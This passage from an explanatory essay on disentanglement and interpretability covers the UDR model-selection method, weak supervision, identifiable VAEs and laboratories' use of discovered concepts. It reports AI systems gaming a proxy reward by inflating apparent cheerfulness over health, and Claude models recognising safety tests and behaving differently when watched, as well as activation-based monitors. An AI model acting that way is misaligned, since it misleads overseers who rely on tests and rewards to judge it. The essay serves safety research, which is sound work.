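A candidate that looks right in ordinary data may still be a bad target to optimize. In Funke and colleagues' example, the accurate model estimates the first attribute as 0.81 times the measurement of that attribute plus 0.14 times the measurement of the second. Suppose the first attribute is a patient's health, the second is how cheerful the patient seems, and an AI system's reward is the estimate of health. Making the patient seem one unit more cheerful raises the reward by 0.14, even if the patient's health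 doesn't change. If raising cheerfulness by one unit takes less than about a sixth of the effort of raising health by one unit, the system gets more reward for its effort by working only on cheerfulness.

The estimate was reasonable when it was only a prediction, because healthy patients were more cheerful. The system's actions then break the correlation between health and cheerfulness. A small amount of another factor mixed into a variable would barely lower a disentanglement score, but it can therefore matter a lot once a system optimises that variable.

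Wentworth's claim is about the inputs to human values, but a system with separate, accurate variables for health, freedom and honesty would still need to know how to act when they conflict. The argument gives no reason to think that people could read those trade-offs from the same variables.

### Choosing runs that agree

Duan and colleagues' Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) is a method for picking models without labels. It assumes that disentangled VAEs resemble each other, because they all follow the axes that the diagonal posterior favours, while entangled VAEs differ from one another.

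1. Train many models with different settings and seeds.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. Within each pair, compare every latent variable of one model with every latent variable of the other, ignoring their order and sign. The score is high if each informative latent variable strongly matches exactly one in the other model.
4. Give each model the median of its scores.

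If two models have the same two latent variables, their score is 1. If one model's latent variables are a 45-degree rotation of the other's, each has a correlation of 0.71 with both of the other model's latent variables. The score is then 0.35 when similarity is measured by correlation.

Across the models tested, UDR's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with those from four scores that use labels. This rose to 0.60 when UDR also compared models with different settings. The four label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so UDR did almost as well without any labels. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 means UDR and a label-based score would rank two models in the same order 69% of the time, compared with 74% for two label-based scores.

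UDR also needed few comparisons per model. On dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45. It predicted the fairness of a later classification task slightly better than the labelled scores did, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.72.

But runs can agree on the same wrong factors. In the example of the two school tests, every fully trained linear VAE learns the same mixture of coaching and reading ability, so every run would get the highest possible UDR score. The similar mixtures in Zietlow and colleagues' failed 3DShapes runs also contradict the assumption that every entangled model is different. Duan and colleagues limit that assumption to datasets that have not been altered to mislead a VAE.

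"Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning" describes two other weaknesses of UDR. It can't detect a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model resembles it. It also doesn't penalise a model for leaving out some of the factors, and such models often score higher than complete ones. If every run left out the tick on the consent form, the UDR scores wouldn't show that it was missing.

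### Labels, pairs and contexts

A little supervision addresses some of these weaknesses. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2020), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained over 52,000 models and found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to choose good models. On dSprites, 0.01% is about 74 images. The labels could also be imprecise or incomplete. Träuble and colleagues used a few labels to correct the latent variables of models already trained on correlated data.

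Another kind of supervision uses pairs of images that share some factors, such as two frames of a video in which only one object has moved. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that knowing how many factors changed between the images is enough, without knowing which ones. Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't need that number. It encodes both images, treats the latent variables that differ least as shared, and gives both images the same value for those. If a latent variable mixes position and size, it changes whenever either factor does, so it can less often be given the same value for both images without losing information.

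Träuble and colleagues found that such pairs also helped when the factors were correlated. But the images must still be suitable, since Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs, failed on XYSquares.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that extra information about each example can make a VAE identifiable. Suppose every picture comes with a known context *u*, such as the place where someone took it. Within each context, the *n* factors are independent Gaussians, and their means and variances differ between contexts. Now compare the probability of a picture in context *u* with its probability in a reference context 0. If there is no pixel noise, the decoder's effect on the density is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

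$$\log\frac{p(x|u)}{p(x|0)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i(u)\,w_i + b_i(u)\,w_i^2\big) + c(u).$$

A learned code *z* that fits the data in every context must give the same ratio, though its coefficients may differ. With 2*n* contexts besides the reference, and enough variety among them, we can solve these equations to write each z<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>i</sub>² as weighted sums of the *w*<sub>j</sub> and *w*<sub>j</sub>², plus constants. If z<sub>i</sub> contained both *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, its square would contain the product *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>, which no such sum includes. Similarly, if z<sub>i</sub> contained *w*<sub>1</sub>², its square would contain a fourth power. So each latent variable is a single factor, apart from scale and shift.

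With six factors, this argument requires 13 contexts. The factors must also be independent within each context, and their distributions must change between contexts in sufficiently different ways. The context doesn't help identify a factor whose distribution is the same in every context. The theorem avoids the impossibility result because the context is extra data, which has to be relevant to the factors people want to find.

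These forms of supervision are easy to provide when the factors are position and colour. A few dozen labels can be enough to identify which of a model's variables tracks a disc's size, because people agree about size and can measure it. Labels for harm or consent require judgement, and people may disagree about the cases that matter most. Labels used only to choose between trained models also can't help if none of the models represents the concept.

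### How laboratories use discovered concepts

AI laboratories increasingly use unsupervised methods to suggest what to investigate, and then test the suggestions in other ways. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a language model's representations of which people and places it can recall facts about. Nanda and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are powerful for this kind of discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

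One example comes from a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and a large unsupervised search with sparse autoencoders did not find a better one. However, someone had to suspect test recognition before they could write the prompts.

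*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) looks for concepts by training one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The objective rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the meanings of the words are also non-identifiable. If both copies consistently swapped the meanings of two words, they could rebuild the activation just as well. Training probably favours the ordinary meanings because both copies start from a model that already uses the words normally. This inductive bias comes from human language, so it may be better suited to finding human concepts than pixel variance is.

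The descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers notice cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their findings with independent methods.

Other researchers have returned to individual neurons. A network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating a layer of neurons changes what the network computes. The rotation argument doesn't apply to neurons, so their axes could be meaningful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as a separate job. In *Neurons as an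 Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

If these results hold up, a large part of a language model may be much easier to read than researchers believed a few years ago. But the concept a neuron represents can still have different boundaries from the human one. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for stories of other voyages and the steam engines of the time. This is harmless if the aim is to learn what the neuron is about, but it matters more if the neuron is meant to define a forbidden action, because its response to borderline cases then determines what the system may do.

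Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons they selected without any training detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. So for a concept as broad as harm, existing variables are a good starting point, but labelled examples usually improve detection.

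*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

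### Testing a candidate concept

A convincing description of a variable is weak evidence on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Brain activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures because the standard statistical analysis tested many locations without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend treating each finding as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. One simple test is to run the same method on an untrained network.

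Testing a method on a network with random weights can show that it finds patterns too easily, but not whether a real pattern is the right concept. Funke and colleagues' measure of disentanglement is more useful for that because it checks whether predictions stay accurate when the usual correlations change. To test a variable that seems to track consent, researchers would need examples in which the usual signs of consent are misleading, such as a signature given under threat or a sincere agreement that nobody wrote down. People have to find and label those examples, and a variable that passes could still fail in a situation they didn't think of.
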